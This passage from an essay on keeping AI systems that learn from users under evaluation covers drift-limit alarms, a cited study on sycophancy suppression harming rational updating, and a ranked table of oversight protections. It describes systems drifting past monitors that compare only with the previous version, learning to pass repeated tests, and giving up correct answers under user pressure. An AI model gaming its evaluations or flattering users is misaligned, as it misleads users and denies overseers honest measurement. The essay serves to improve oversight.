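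The Oxford essay suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and keeping logs of what it learned. The effect of a drift limit depends on which version is the reference point. Suppose an assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests at release and loses half a percentage point with each update. An alarm set to sound when the rate falls more than two points below the previous version's would never sound, even though the rate would be 88% after 20 updates. An alarm with the same threshold that compared each version with the original would sound at the fifth update.

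Repeated tests can also become training data, and the system can then learn to pass them. Evaluators could reduce this risk by testing a copy of the system and deleting it afterwards. All these proposals remain largely untested on systems that learn from real users.

### The cost of overcorrection

Models trained to resist pressure from users may also ignore good corrections, a side effect that Shapira and colleagues saw when they made models less deferential. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues had four small open models answer questions. When a model was right, a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer without giving reasons, and when it was wrong, it received a note with real evidence. Before any special training, three of the models gave up between 50% and 74% of their right answers, while the fourth, Qwen3, gave up 17%. All four corrected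 between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers.

In one case, training a Llama model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions cut the rate at which it gave up right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong answers by 53.7 points. If every challenge to a right answer came without evidence and every challenge to a wrong one came with it, the training would increase the number of right answers only if fewer than 38% of the challenged answers were wrong, because 32.9 / (32.9 + 53.7) = 0.38.

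Training for both goals together helped, but no model improved at both on all four question sets. Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviours share many internal components. Adjusting each behaviour separately inside the models gave modest gains on one question set. In a system that learns from its users, a defence against flattery could also block the few honest complaints that dependent users still make.

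### Which protections survive growing dependence

No experiment has compared these protections as people come to rely on a system, so the order below is a judgment based on what each one requires of users.

| Rank | Protection | What growing dependence does to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests and recorded outcomes | Little harm, and wider use produces more outcomes to record |
| 2 | Repeated evaluation by outsiders | Little harm, unless the evaluators also come to need the developer |
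| 3 | Ratings after the outcome | Works for inattentive users, but misses those who leave or whose wishes have changed |
| 4 | Judgments recorded first | Works while skilled people who don't rely on the system remain |
| 5 | Critic models that show evidence | Works only while raters still check the evidence |
| 6 | AI judges without human checks | Needs nothing from users, but shared mistakes go unnoticed |

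The top two protections work best in areas such as programming, where users' feedback was already fairly easy to check. Personal advice often has no test and no agreed outcome, so developers have to rely on the third and fourth. Developers could recruit raters who do not use the system early on and pay them to keep practising without it, since such people will be harder to find once nearly everyone in a field relies on AI.
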